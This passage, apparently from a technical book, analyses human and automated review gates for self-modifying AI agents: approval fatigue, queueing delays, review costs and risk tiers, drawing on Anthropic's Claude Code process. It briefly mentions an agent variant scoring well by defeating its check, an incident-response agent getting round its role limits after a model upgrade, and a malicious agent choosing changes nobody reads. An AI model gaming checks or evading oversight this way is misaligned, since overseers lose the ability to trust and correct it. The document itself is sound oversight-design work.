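Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, turned them into questions an operator can ask about a running gate. The last column applies them to the support agent.

| Condition | What the person needs | How the support agent's gate could fail |
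|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to stop or alter this particular change | The new tool goes live after 24 hours if nobody has answered |
| Epistemic access | The relevant evidence, before the change takes effect | The screen names the tool but not the records it can open |
| Self-control | Freedom and attention to make a real judgement | The person has 200 requests to clear before lunch |
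| Fitting intentions | The intention to look for the risk in question, and preparation for doing so | The person thinks that the job is to keep releases on schedule |

Approval fatigue is mainly a failure of self-control in this sense. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. A reviewer who has all the authority and information the job requires can still lose attention when the queue is long. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds the condition that the error itself must be detectable. Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to judge whether the order-number instruction should be deleted if nobody recorded its purpose.

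A gate can appear to work but lack causal power. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an agent was not allowed to make alone, and an audit later found ways for actions to go ahead without a person. For example, some scripts carried on when a required component was missing. Jarmak recommends testing for such gaps in an isolated copy of the system by removing each component of the gate in turn, rejecting a change, letting a request time out and editing a change after approval, then checking what ran. This advice comes from one engineer's experience, and Jarmak acknowledges that nobody has tested the four conditions empirically as a set.

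An operator can also make careless approval harder. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with an AI system's advice. Explanations of the advice did not stop people from relying on it too much. Steps that forced them to think, such as having to answer before seeing the AI's answer, reduced this overreliance but did not eliminate it. People disliked the most effective versions most, so an operator who kept only the popular ones would probably lose the benefit.

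Jarmak suggests asking reviewers at the gate to make a specific claim instead of ticking a box. Before approving the order-search tool, for example, the person might have to answer "Whose orders can the agent now open, and what stops a stranger from asking for them?" The answer could still be wrong, but it would be hard to write without looking at the change.

### When human review gives false assurance

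Rules about AI often require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required oversight to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

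People sometimes accept an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Police in London who were checking a live facial-recognition system believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and other research found that judges tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green notes, though, that child-welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A person's refusal is still not necessarily an improvement, and the operator's two vetoes in the trading agent's case may have been mistakes.

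Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it moves the blame to the person who approved the decision. On a software team, that person could be an engineer who had thirty seconds to approve a change and no practical way to investigate it.

These findings come from courts, police forces and welfare offices, and reviewing code is easier in some respects. Jarmak points out that a code reviewer can read the exact diff, run tests, look up the history and delay the change. An official deciding whether a defendant is dangerous can't run a test to find out. People also catch close to half of the bugs in the projects that CRBugBench covers, so their review clearly has some value. It is much less certain how useful their review remains when an agent writes the changes and sends them all day.

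Green would require an institution that relies on human oversight to show evidence that people can do the job before it adopts the system. The operator of a review gate could gather this evidence by borrowing Anthropic's method. The operator would occasionally put a change with a known fault into the queue, set up so that it can't go live, and record whether the person stops it. Recording how often the person stops sound changes in the same queue would give the false-alarm rate.

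The approval rate is a poor substitute for this test. In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query that an agent writes, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, yet without the reviewer the agent would keep making the same mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent. If the person at the support agent's gate has approved the last hundred changes, that record doesn't show whether the agent has become reliable or the person has stopped reading.

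## How much does review slow the agent's improvement?

Review delays changes, takes up a reviewer's time, costs money, and loses any sound changes the reviewer refuses. These effects can vary separately. A person might need only ten minutes to judge the support agent's order-search tool but not look at it until the next morning, while a model could start at once but cost $20. Most measurements of these effects come from ordinary software teams. For agents that modify themselves, the best guide is arithmetic, using figures from real systems where they exist.

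### The length of one cycle

If an agent waits for a decision on each change before it starts the next, one cycle lasts

T = t(propose) + t(test) + t(review)

Suppose the agent works around the clock and takes 30 minutes to propose and test a change. The table uses two review times. A model takes 20 minutes, the average in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), and a person takes 8.8 hours, the median for the trading agent in *AllPath*. The last column assumes the agent becomes ten times faster, so that proposing and testing take 3 minutes.

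| Review | Length of cycle | Changes per day | Changes per day with a tenfold faster agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 48 | 480 |
| Model, 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 29 | 63 |
| Person, 8.8 hours | 9.3 hours | 2.6 | 2.7 |

If a person reviews each change and the review takes most of the time, making the agent ten times faster barely speeds up its improvement. This is an example of Amdahl's law: the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part.

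The 30 minutes is an assumption. Testing can take much longer, and the longer it takes, the smaller the proportion by which review slows the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or one every 4.2 hours. Waiting 20 minutes for a model to review each agent would have made the run about 8% longer, while waiting 8.8 hours for a person to review each one would have extended it to about six weeks.

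The delay also matters only if the agent would have used the time. The trading agent proposed its revisions after the market closed, so waiting for a decision before the next opening did little to slow its improvement.

When the reviewing model refuses a sound change, the agent loses a whole cycle. If every proposal were sound and the model refused 10% of them, the 29 changes a day would fall to 26. If it refused 58%, as the strictest reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did with correct code, only 12 would take effect. A reviewer that often refuses sound changes can therefore slow an agent more than the 20-minute wait does.

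### When proposals arrive faster than decisions

An agent that waits for each decision never has more than one change in the queue. Queues form when several agents share a reviewer, or when one agent keeps proposing changes without waiting. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival to the decision on it:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of changes the reviewer can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive per day. A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day spends a tenth of a day on each. With 8 arrivals a day, W is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day, most of it waiting. With 9.5 arrivals, W is two days, so a 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay. If 10 or more arrive each day, the queue keeps growing.

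The formula assumes that one reviewer takes changes in order of arrival and that proposals arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Its results are averages over a long run. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day, the delays would be 0.3 days and about one day instead. The delays would be longer if proposals arrived in bursts. In all these cases, the delay rises steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity.

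Resubmissions also add to the reviewer's load. Suppose the agents write 8 new changes a day and the reviewer sends back a fifth of all submissions for another attempt. The reviewer then receives 8/(1 − 0.2) = 10 submissions a day, which is the most the reviewer can handle, and the queue grows without limit.

A long queue also creates extra work. At 9.5 arrivals a day, an average of 19 changes are waiting or under review, and each time another change goes live, the gate has to compare them with the new version.

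When a reviewer is near capacity, submitting slightly fewer changes can shorten the delay a lot. Going from 9.5 changes a day to 8 would cut the delay from two days to half a day, which is one reason to exempt some low-risk changes from review.

### Delays in ordinary software teams

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard University, studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they identified when each company began using AI coding tools and compared changes before and after adoption across companies that adopted at different times.

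Companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after they adopted coding agents. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often and left 35% more comments per pull request. The rate at which companies completed tasks and larger features showed no statistically significant change.

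Slower review probably absorbed some of the extra code, but the study does not show that it absorbed all of it. Finished software could also have increased by too little to detect. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, suggested other explanations when it wrote about a preliminary version of the study, including that many teams wait on design decisions and that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing. Jellyfish also said then that pull requests were moving faster, the opposite of the later result. Chen and Stratton caution that many companies are still working out how to use agents, as Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports, and that better AI code could shrink the bottleneck.

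Another large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), did find an increase in finished software among developers on GitHub. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives the study's figures for agents that write code alongside a developer: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. These include testing and other work as well as review, so the gap between 65% and 20% doesn't measure how much review alone slows releases.

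*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, total pull requests had reached 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

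The queueing formula assumes that reviewers work the same way as the queue grows, but at this company people reviewed less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company avoided much of the delay by having people review less, so its waiting times alone would understate the extra code's effect on review.

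Waiting times also show that careful human review had not become faster. He and colleagues measured the time from the first edit to the merge and tracked the 90th percentile, the time exceeded by the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. It rose to nearly 66 hours in 2025 and then fell again. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73 hours in 2026, still above its earlier level of about 63.

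The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is somewhat reassuring about the lighter review, but many faults don't lead to a reversal, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how easy the code is to maintain.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced in 2025, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The label was not assigned at random, so the labelled pull requests may have been harder to review in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

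The wait for a first human review was shorter in public projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined pull requests by five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. The median wait was between one and four hours for four of the agents and 12.6 hours for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the others. Kraishan considers size a plausible explanation for the longer wait. The figures are old, and review records covered only 5% to 51% of each agent's pull requests, so they can't be used to rank today's agents.

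Companies that sell tools for software teams report similar delays, though they benefit from customers believing in the problem. According to figures from one such vendor, Faros AI, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and the average pull request grew by 154%. LinearB, another vendor, says that pull requests are stalling at review and merge.

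These studies suggest that when AI writes more code, people can't give all of it enough attention, and a team may then review less carefully without deciding to. They are only indirect evidence about reviewing an agent's changes to its own code. An ordinary pull request can wait for days because nobody needs it yet, while an operator who wants the agent to improve would probably respond sooner.

### The price of an automated review

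In March 2026, Anthropic introduced Code Review, which sends several AI agents to examine each pull request. The average review took about 20 minutes and generally cost $15 to $25. At that price, reviewing 29 changes a day would cost $435 to $725 a day. Reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 new agents would have added $1,200 to $2,000 to the run's cost of roughly $22,000.

At this price, reviewing a change can cost as much as writing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, when each developer submitted about 44 pull requests. That is roughly $19 per pull request, not counting the developer's time or other tools.

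Claude Opus 5.5 did cheaper reviews on SecPRBench, at 1.4 minutes and $0.44 each. With reviews that short, the agent in the first table could make 46 changes a day instead of 29, and the reviews would cost about $20 a day. But Opus 5.5 looked only for security faults, while Code Review looks for bugs of every kind and has agents check one another's findings. An operator would have to test whether the more expensive review stops more of the faults that matter.

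If a reviewer costs an employer $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a diff, the review costs $25, which is no more than Code Review costs. The main disadvantage of using a person is then the wait before the review begins. Code Review doesn't remove that wait, because it comments on pull requests but leaves approval to a person. A gate that used it in the same way would add its 20 minutes to the human delay.

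### Reviewing only the version that is adopted

In an offline search, the operator can limit review to the version that is about to replace the live agent. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would have meant one review instead of 80. Even an 8.8-hour wait for that review would have added less than 3% to a two-week run.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to read a diff that combines many generations of changes. A record of every step helps, but reading all of it would use up the time the operator had saved. If the reviewer finds a serious fault in an early generation, the operator may also have to discard everything built on it. A search that rewards high scores, for example, could spend days building on a variant that scored well by defeating its check.

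This approach also relies on the sandbox to contain the unreviewed versions, and it doesn't suit an agent that edits the code it is running on. A live agent could run the search on a copy of itself and submit the best version, but it couldn't use any of the improvements until the search ended.

### Grouping changes

An agent can also submit several changes for one decision, which saves time when most of the delay is waiting. If the agent prepares five changes in 150 minutes and a person decides on all of them 8.8 hours later, the cycle takes 11.3 hours. That works out to about 10.6 changes a day, compared with 2.6 when the agent submits them one at a time. Grouping saves much less when most of the delay is reading, and it saves nothing if a reviewing model needs 20 minutes for one change and 100 minutes for five.

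When changes are reviewed as a group, one faulty change can hold up the whole group. Suppose each change has a 10% chance of being faulty, the reviewer catches every fault, and the gate discards any group that contains one. Suppose also that the decision always takes 8.8 hours.

| Changes in a group | Changes reviewed per day | Chance that the whole group is sound | Changes that go live per day |
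|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 59% | 6.3 |
| 7 | 13.7 | 48% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 35% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 25.5 | 12% | 3.1 |

Under these assumptions, groups of about seven changes work best, and groups of 20 do little better than single changes. The best size would be smaller if faults were more common, and larger if the gate could remove only the faulty change, though the others would then need testing without it.

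The table makes large groups of changes look better than they are, because it assumes that reviewers find every fault however much they have to read. On CRBugBench, reviewers were less likely to find a bug in a large diff or in one that mixed several kinds of change. Anthropic reports that Code Review found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 in those with fewer than 50. The rate was therefore below 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large pull requests and above 10 in the small ones. The reviewers may have missed more in the large ones, though large changes may also contain more routine code.

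Developers seem to submit larger changes when AI writes the code. One practitioner quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) describes writing three to four times as much code but submitting it in fewer, larger pieces. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, describes an enormous pull request that came from several days' work on a feature for an agent. An operator who rewards an agent for getting through review quickly could encourage it to submit larger changes too.

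A better method is to keep the diffs separate but review them together. The support agent could submit its new tool, prompt edit and retry loop as three diffs, and a person could read them in one sitting. This removes most of the waiting, though the person still has to read all three. The person can refuse the retry loop and still approve the tool. If something goes wrong later, the operator can also undo one change without undoing the others.

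### Working ahead in a sandbox

While the agent waits for a decision, it can keep working on a copy of itself in a sandbox. It adds each proposed change to the copy, tests it, and starts on the next. The live version changes only when the reviewer approves a change. If the agent finishes one change every 30 minutes and a person takes 8.8 hours to decide on the first, the agent would have about 17 more ready by then.

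If the agent keeps building on changes that are still awaiting review, some of that work may be wasted. When the reviewer refuses a change, the agent has to rewrite or retest every later change that depends on it. If 17 changes are waiting ahead of the latest one and each has a 10% chance of refusal, the chance that all 17 pass is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. The agent can reduce the waste by working on changes that don't depend on one another, starting each from the approved version. The review gate would still have to test them together.

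The live agent also provides no evidence about changes that are still awaiting review. The support agent can't learn how real customers respond to the new tool until the tool is live, so a change built on it may solve a problem that customers don't have. The agent is using unreviewed code to write its later proposals, so the sandbox has to keep that code away from customers' data, the live scaffold and the gate.

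Working ahead saves the agent's time but not the reviewer's. If an agent produced 48 changes a day and a person could review only 10, about 266 changes would be waiting after a week. The operator therefore has to limit how many undecided changes the agent may have at once. With a limit of five, the agent would have to stop and wait for a decision about two hours after submitting the first change, but a refusal would spoil at most four later changes.

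## Which changes can go live without a person?

An operator can also shorten the queue by letting some changes skip human review. To do this, the operator sorts changes into risk tiers, each with its own approval requirement. The support agent might correct a spelling mistake in an error log without asking anyone, but need two people's approval to raise its own refund limit. The operator has to decide which changes belong in each tier and how much evidence to require before leaving people out.

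### How the Claude Code team sorts its changes

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses tiers of this kind. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the scaffold it runs in when it works as a coding agent. The post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the process.

Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, lands 65% of the team's product-engineering pull requests. This is closer to self-modification than most of the evidence on review. It isn't quite the same because, according to Clinton, Anthropic's engineers still set the intent behind the code that Claude writes.

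A typical change goes through these steps:

- Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the first agent's work.
- After Claude or an engineer opens the pull request, a wider set of automatic tests runs. Any failure blocks the change.
- Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Only findings with enough votes become comments.
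- A separate security review runs. An open finding from either review blocks the change.
- A classifier reads the change and assigns a risk tier, which determines how many people must approve it.
- The tests run again on the latest version with the change applied, because two changes that pass separately can fail together.
- Anthropic's employees usually try new behaviour before customers do. It sits behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release.

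@IT, a Japanese technology site, summarises the three tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

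In this scheme, at least one person must review every system prompt change, which fits the evidence that AI reviewers miss most of the concerns people raise about instruction files. However, the scheme also puts wording changes in the lowest tier, and a prompt edit is a wording change. "Ask for the order number first" is harmless on a help page but changes the agent's behaviour in a prompt, so the tier has to depend on where the text goes as well as what it says.

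The classifier is a weak point, because a risky change that it labels low-risk can go live without anyone seeing it. To protect against this, the team uses a second classifier that can require human review even when the tier doesn't, and some parts of the code always need human review. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the updater and the files that control the automatic tests among those parts. Ordinary code can enforce such a list, so the list still works when both classifiers make the same mistake.

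### What the results show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later undid fell by more than 40%. These figures come from Anthropic, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked them.

The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number reverted rises. Suppose the team had merged 1,000 changes in one month and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If it later merged 2,000 in a month and the share fell by 40%, to 3%, it would have reverted 60. The average change would be more reliable, but users would have met slightly more faults.

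The revert figures also include only faults that someone noticed. A change that makes the agent slightly worse at its job may never be reverted. The team can deal with other faults by turning off a flag or writing a further fix, which may not count as a revert. Wang says the team also watches the rate of incidents, which should catch some of what reverts miss. Some of the credit may belong to newer models writing better code, rather than to the review process. The figures also combine the three tiers, so they don't show how the changes that no person approved turned out.

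Anthropic has also checked whether its automated reviews would have caught the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. According to Clinton, the reviews would have caught about a third of them. These bugs were probably difficult to catch, since they had got past the checks in use at the time, but automated review alone would still have let about two thirds of them through.

Clinton's one example from outside Anthropic is Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Intercom doubled its deployment rate while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. As with Anthropic's comparison, other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to these results.

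### Fifty rounds in one night

One pull request to an internal tool at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. The team traced the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first review. The reviewer had been finding a few more of the old bugs each time. The other 41% presumably came from the repairs.

In a tier without human approval, a clean review is the final assessment before a change goes live. The 50 rounds show that one clean review can be weak evidence that a change has no bugs. If a reviewer notices any given bug half the time, a change with one bug will pass its first review half the time.

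Under the team's new rules for repeat reviews, the reviewer stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The average number of reviews before a pass fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

Those figures would also improve if the reviewer became less thorough. To guard against this, the team keeps a collection of past changes that caused incidents or needed reverting, in which engineers have identified the bug. It runs the reviewer on the collection every day and after any change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model. The operator of a self-modifying agent could build a similar collection from the agent's bad changes, though it would still lack faults that nobody had noticed.

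### Does a person need to read the code?

Wang says that asking whether a human read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. This is hard to dismiss because people would struggle to read every change. In Anthropic's main repository, which doesn't include Claude Code, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take 7,500 hours a day, the work of more than 900 full-time reviewers. Approval fatigue would also make many of those reviews worth little.

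The software developer who writes as paddo agrees with Wang's point but objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. Clinton says Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". That is doubtful if they all run on the same family of models, since even models from different companies missed many of the same vulnerabilities in SecPRBench.

To test the objection, paddo looked through five weeks of logs from personal projects. In 51 cases, a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude, and in 29 of those it found at least one serious bug. One bug made the software count a refund twice after a payment service timed out, much like the support agent's mistake.

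These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Twelve of the 29 cases came from one pull request, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were correct. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. The logs are still a reason to try a reviewer from another company before asking a person, since it costs little and removes one source of shared mistakes.

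Anthropic's teaching material is more cautious than the Claude Code team. *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to require approval from a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the program. Automated reviews look for bugs, and people consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. This division of work is sensible for a self-modifying agent, because the operator's vetoes in the trading agent's case were about intentions, not bugs.

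Reading code also teaches people how a program works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that none of its members keeps a complete picture of the code. The team says nobody needs to, because Claude can explain any part in minutes. This answer is weaker when the agent explaining the code is also the one under review, so an operator in that position should get the explanation from a trusted model.

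### Claude Approvals

In November 2026, Anthropic began offering a similar process to other companies as part of Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub. One of them, Claude Approvals, can approve a change if the team's policy allows it. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a small example from Anthropic. A customer had misunderstood a page of documentation, so a product manager asked Claude Tag about a fix. Claude Tag wrote one, which passed the reviews and Claude Approvals and went live that evening.

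A team writes its policy as a list of rules. Each rule names the files it covers, the number of people who must approve, and whether Claude may approve. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier's judgement of the risk. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives examples in which two people must approve changes to billing code, and one person must approve changes to test data after the automated review has passed.

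Claude Approvals reads the policy from the approved version of the code, so a change can't loosen the rules for its own approval. It could still loosen them for the next change, so the policy file needs a strict rule of its own. Osmani (2026) describes a related precaution in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. The /ship command, which commits a developer's work and opens a pull request, does not commit edits to files that set rules, such as CLAUDE.md. The developer has to commit those edits by hand.

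Several settings provide less protection than they seem to. The author of a change can count as one of its required approvers, so requiring one person doesn't guarantee that anyone else will look at it. If the rule requires nobody, a bot's change can merge unseen. Allowing Claude to approve a change doesn't start a review, so Claude may approve a change that hasn't been reviewed. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. The check blocks changes only if the team sets GitHub to require it.

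Anthropic recommends starting in observe mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would decide without approving anything. But *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology forum, explains that adding a policy file can stop automatic reviews of the files it covers unless a rule asks for them. In observe mode the check normally ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass, so a change that has lost its only review could still show a passing check.

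### When asking is worth the cost

An operator can estimate whether a person's approval is worth having for a given type of change. Let q be the chance that a fault remains after the automated checks, d the share of such faults that a person would stop, L the loss if one goes live, and c the cost of asking. Without a person, the expected loss is qL. With a person, it is q(1 − d)L, plus the cost c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

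q × d × L > c

Suppose that one change in 200 (0.5%) still has a fault, and that a person would stop half of those. If a fault would cost $100,000, a person's review saves 0.005 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $250 per change on average. If a fault would cost $1,000, the review saves $2.50. If the review itself costs $25, the operator should ask for it in the first case but not in the second. The review breaks even when a fault would cost $10,000.

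The result depends heavily on d, which an operator could easily overestimate. If the person stopped only 5% of the faults, as testers did with dangerous commands late in a long session, asking would save $25 when $100,000 was at stake, which is what asking costs. The operator could get more for the same money by sending that person fewer changes or by showing them what each change does.

Both q and d must also refer to the faults that get past the automated checks. These faults tend to be harder for people to catch too, so a rate measured on ordinary faults will overstate the benefit of asking a person to review the change.

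The cost c includes the reviewer's time, the value lost while a change waits for review, and the value of sound changes that the person wrongly refuses. If an improvement worth $40 a day waits overnight, the value lost in that time is part of c. If the person refuses 10% of sound changes and each is worth $100, this adds about $10.

### How much evidence is enough?

Operators rarely know q or d, but they can estimate the product of the two by having a person review a random sample of the changes that went live without approval. The reviewer reads each change as carefully as if it needed their approval, and counts how many they would have stopped for a real fault.

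Anthropic does something like this. According to Clinton, it logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Before a new AI reviewer gets any authority, it runs in "shadow mode", in which it only posts comments for people to approve. Anthropic's staff also try to get malicious changes past it. These tests are necessary because a sample of ordinary changes may contain no sabotage.

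A small sample can't show that faults are very rare. If a person would find a fault in a share p of the changes, the chance of n clean readings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The table lists how many clean readings it would take, by this formula, to be reasonably confident that asking a person isn't worth $25.

| Loss from one fault | Asking isn't worth it if a person would stop fewer than | Clean readings needed | Cost of the readings |
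|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 change in 40 | 120 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | $30,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | $300,000 |

An operator could collect 120 readings in a few weeks, but hardly any operator of a single agent could collect 12,000 before the agent had changed so much that the early readings no longer applied. A period of observation can therefore provide enough evidence to let low-stakes changes go live without human review, but seldom enough for high-stakes ones.

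A new model may also make the old evidence useless. An incident-response agent at Anthropic found a way around the limits on its role only after its model was upgraded. When the model behind the author agent or the reviewer changes, the reviewer should go back to observation.

### Changes that the average doesn't cover

The rule treats each change as separate from the others, with a known average loss. That is reasonable for a faster search tool that the operator can switch off, but not for changes to permissions or the gate itself, or for any irreversible change.

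Giving the agent a new permission increases the loss from later faults. Suppose a permission raises what a fault could cost from $1,000 to $100,000. If each of the next 200 changes has a 0.5% chance of letting a fault through, one fault will get through on average, and the permission will have added $99,000 to its cost. A calculation that counts only faults in the permission change itself omits this added loss, and that change may contain no fault.

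A change to the gate affects how many faults get through later. If a new prompt for the reviewer raised the chance that a fault remains after review from 0.5% to 2%, the next 1,000 changes would contain 15 more faults. The operator would also have relied on the old 0.5% figure when deciding whether to ask a person. If the change weakened the sampling or the logs, the error in that figure might go unnoticed.

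Average cost is a misleading measure for irreversible changes. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $5 million has an average cost of $50, which the shop could pay many times over, but losing $5 million once would close it. The chance is also hard to estimate, because no sample of realistic size could distinguish it from one ten times larger.

The rule also relies on faults being accidental. An agent that meant harm could choose the kind of change that nobody reads, and the tier's good record would then be no evidence that the next change is safe. And some approval decisions, such as whether couriers may have customers' postcodes, don't depend on finding a fault.

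### Tiers for an agent's own scaffold

The tiers below are an inference from the evidence on code, prompts and permissions. Nobody has tested them on an agent that changes itself.

| Who approves | Changes to the support agent |
|---|---|
| No person, but people read a sample afterwards | Clearer text in a log that the model never reads; a faster order lookup with the same inputs and results; giving up a permission it no longer uses |
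| One person | Edits to its prompt or standing rules; a new way to sort information it can already read; a new retry loop around a tool that only reads; access to another folder of public help articles |
| Two people | New access to customers' records; a new outside host; any change to how it pays refunds or does something else that can't be undone |
| Two people, who make the change themselves | The reviewer's prompt, the protected tests, the rules that assign tiers, the spending limit and the emergency stop |

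The agent may suggest the changes in the last row but can't submit them, because it must not be able to alter the gate. Changes in the first row still have to pass the deterministic checks, a trusted model's review and a replay of old cases.

Every part of the support agent's original proposal would have needed a person's review before going live. Deleting the order-number instruction is a prompt edit, the order-search tool opens customers' records, and the retry loop can repeat a refund. If the agent submitted all three changes in one diff, the strictest tier would apply to all of them, which gives the agent a reason to submit them separately.

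Ordinary code should assign each change's tier wherever it can, using the list of protected files and the comparison of access before and after the change. A classifier can then move a change to a stricter tier but never to a looser one. If the classifier misses something, the change still needs the approval that the code required.

Small changes can add up, so the gate should also count the changes that have gone live without a person's review since the approved baseline, and trigger an assessment of the whole agent after, say, every 20. The right number would depend on how much the agent's results drift between assessments.

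An operator also needs a way to start requiring human approval again. The Claude Code team has no automatic circuit breaker that would require more approvals if reverts or incidents rose, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without people. For the support agent, a single serious fault in the sample could be enough to require a person's approval for every change in the first row until the operator finds out how the fault got through.
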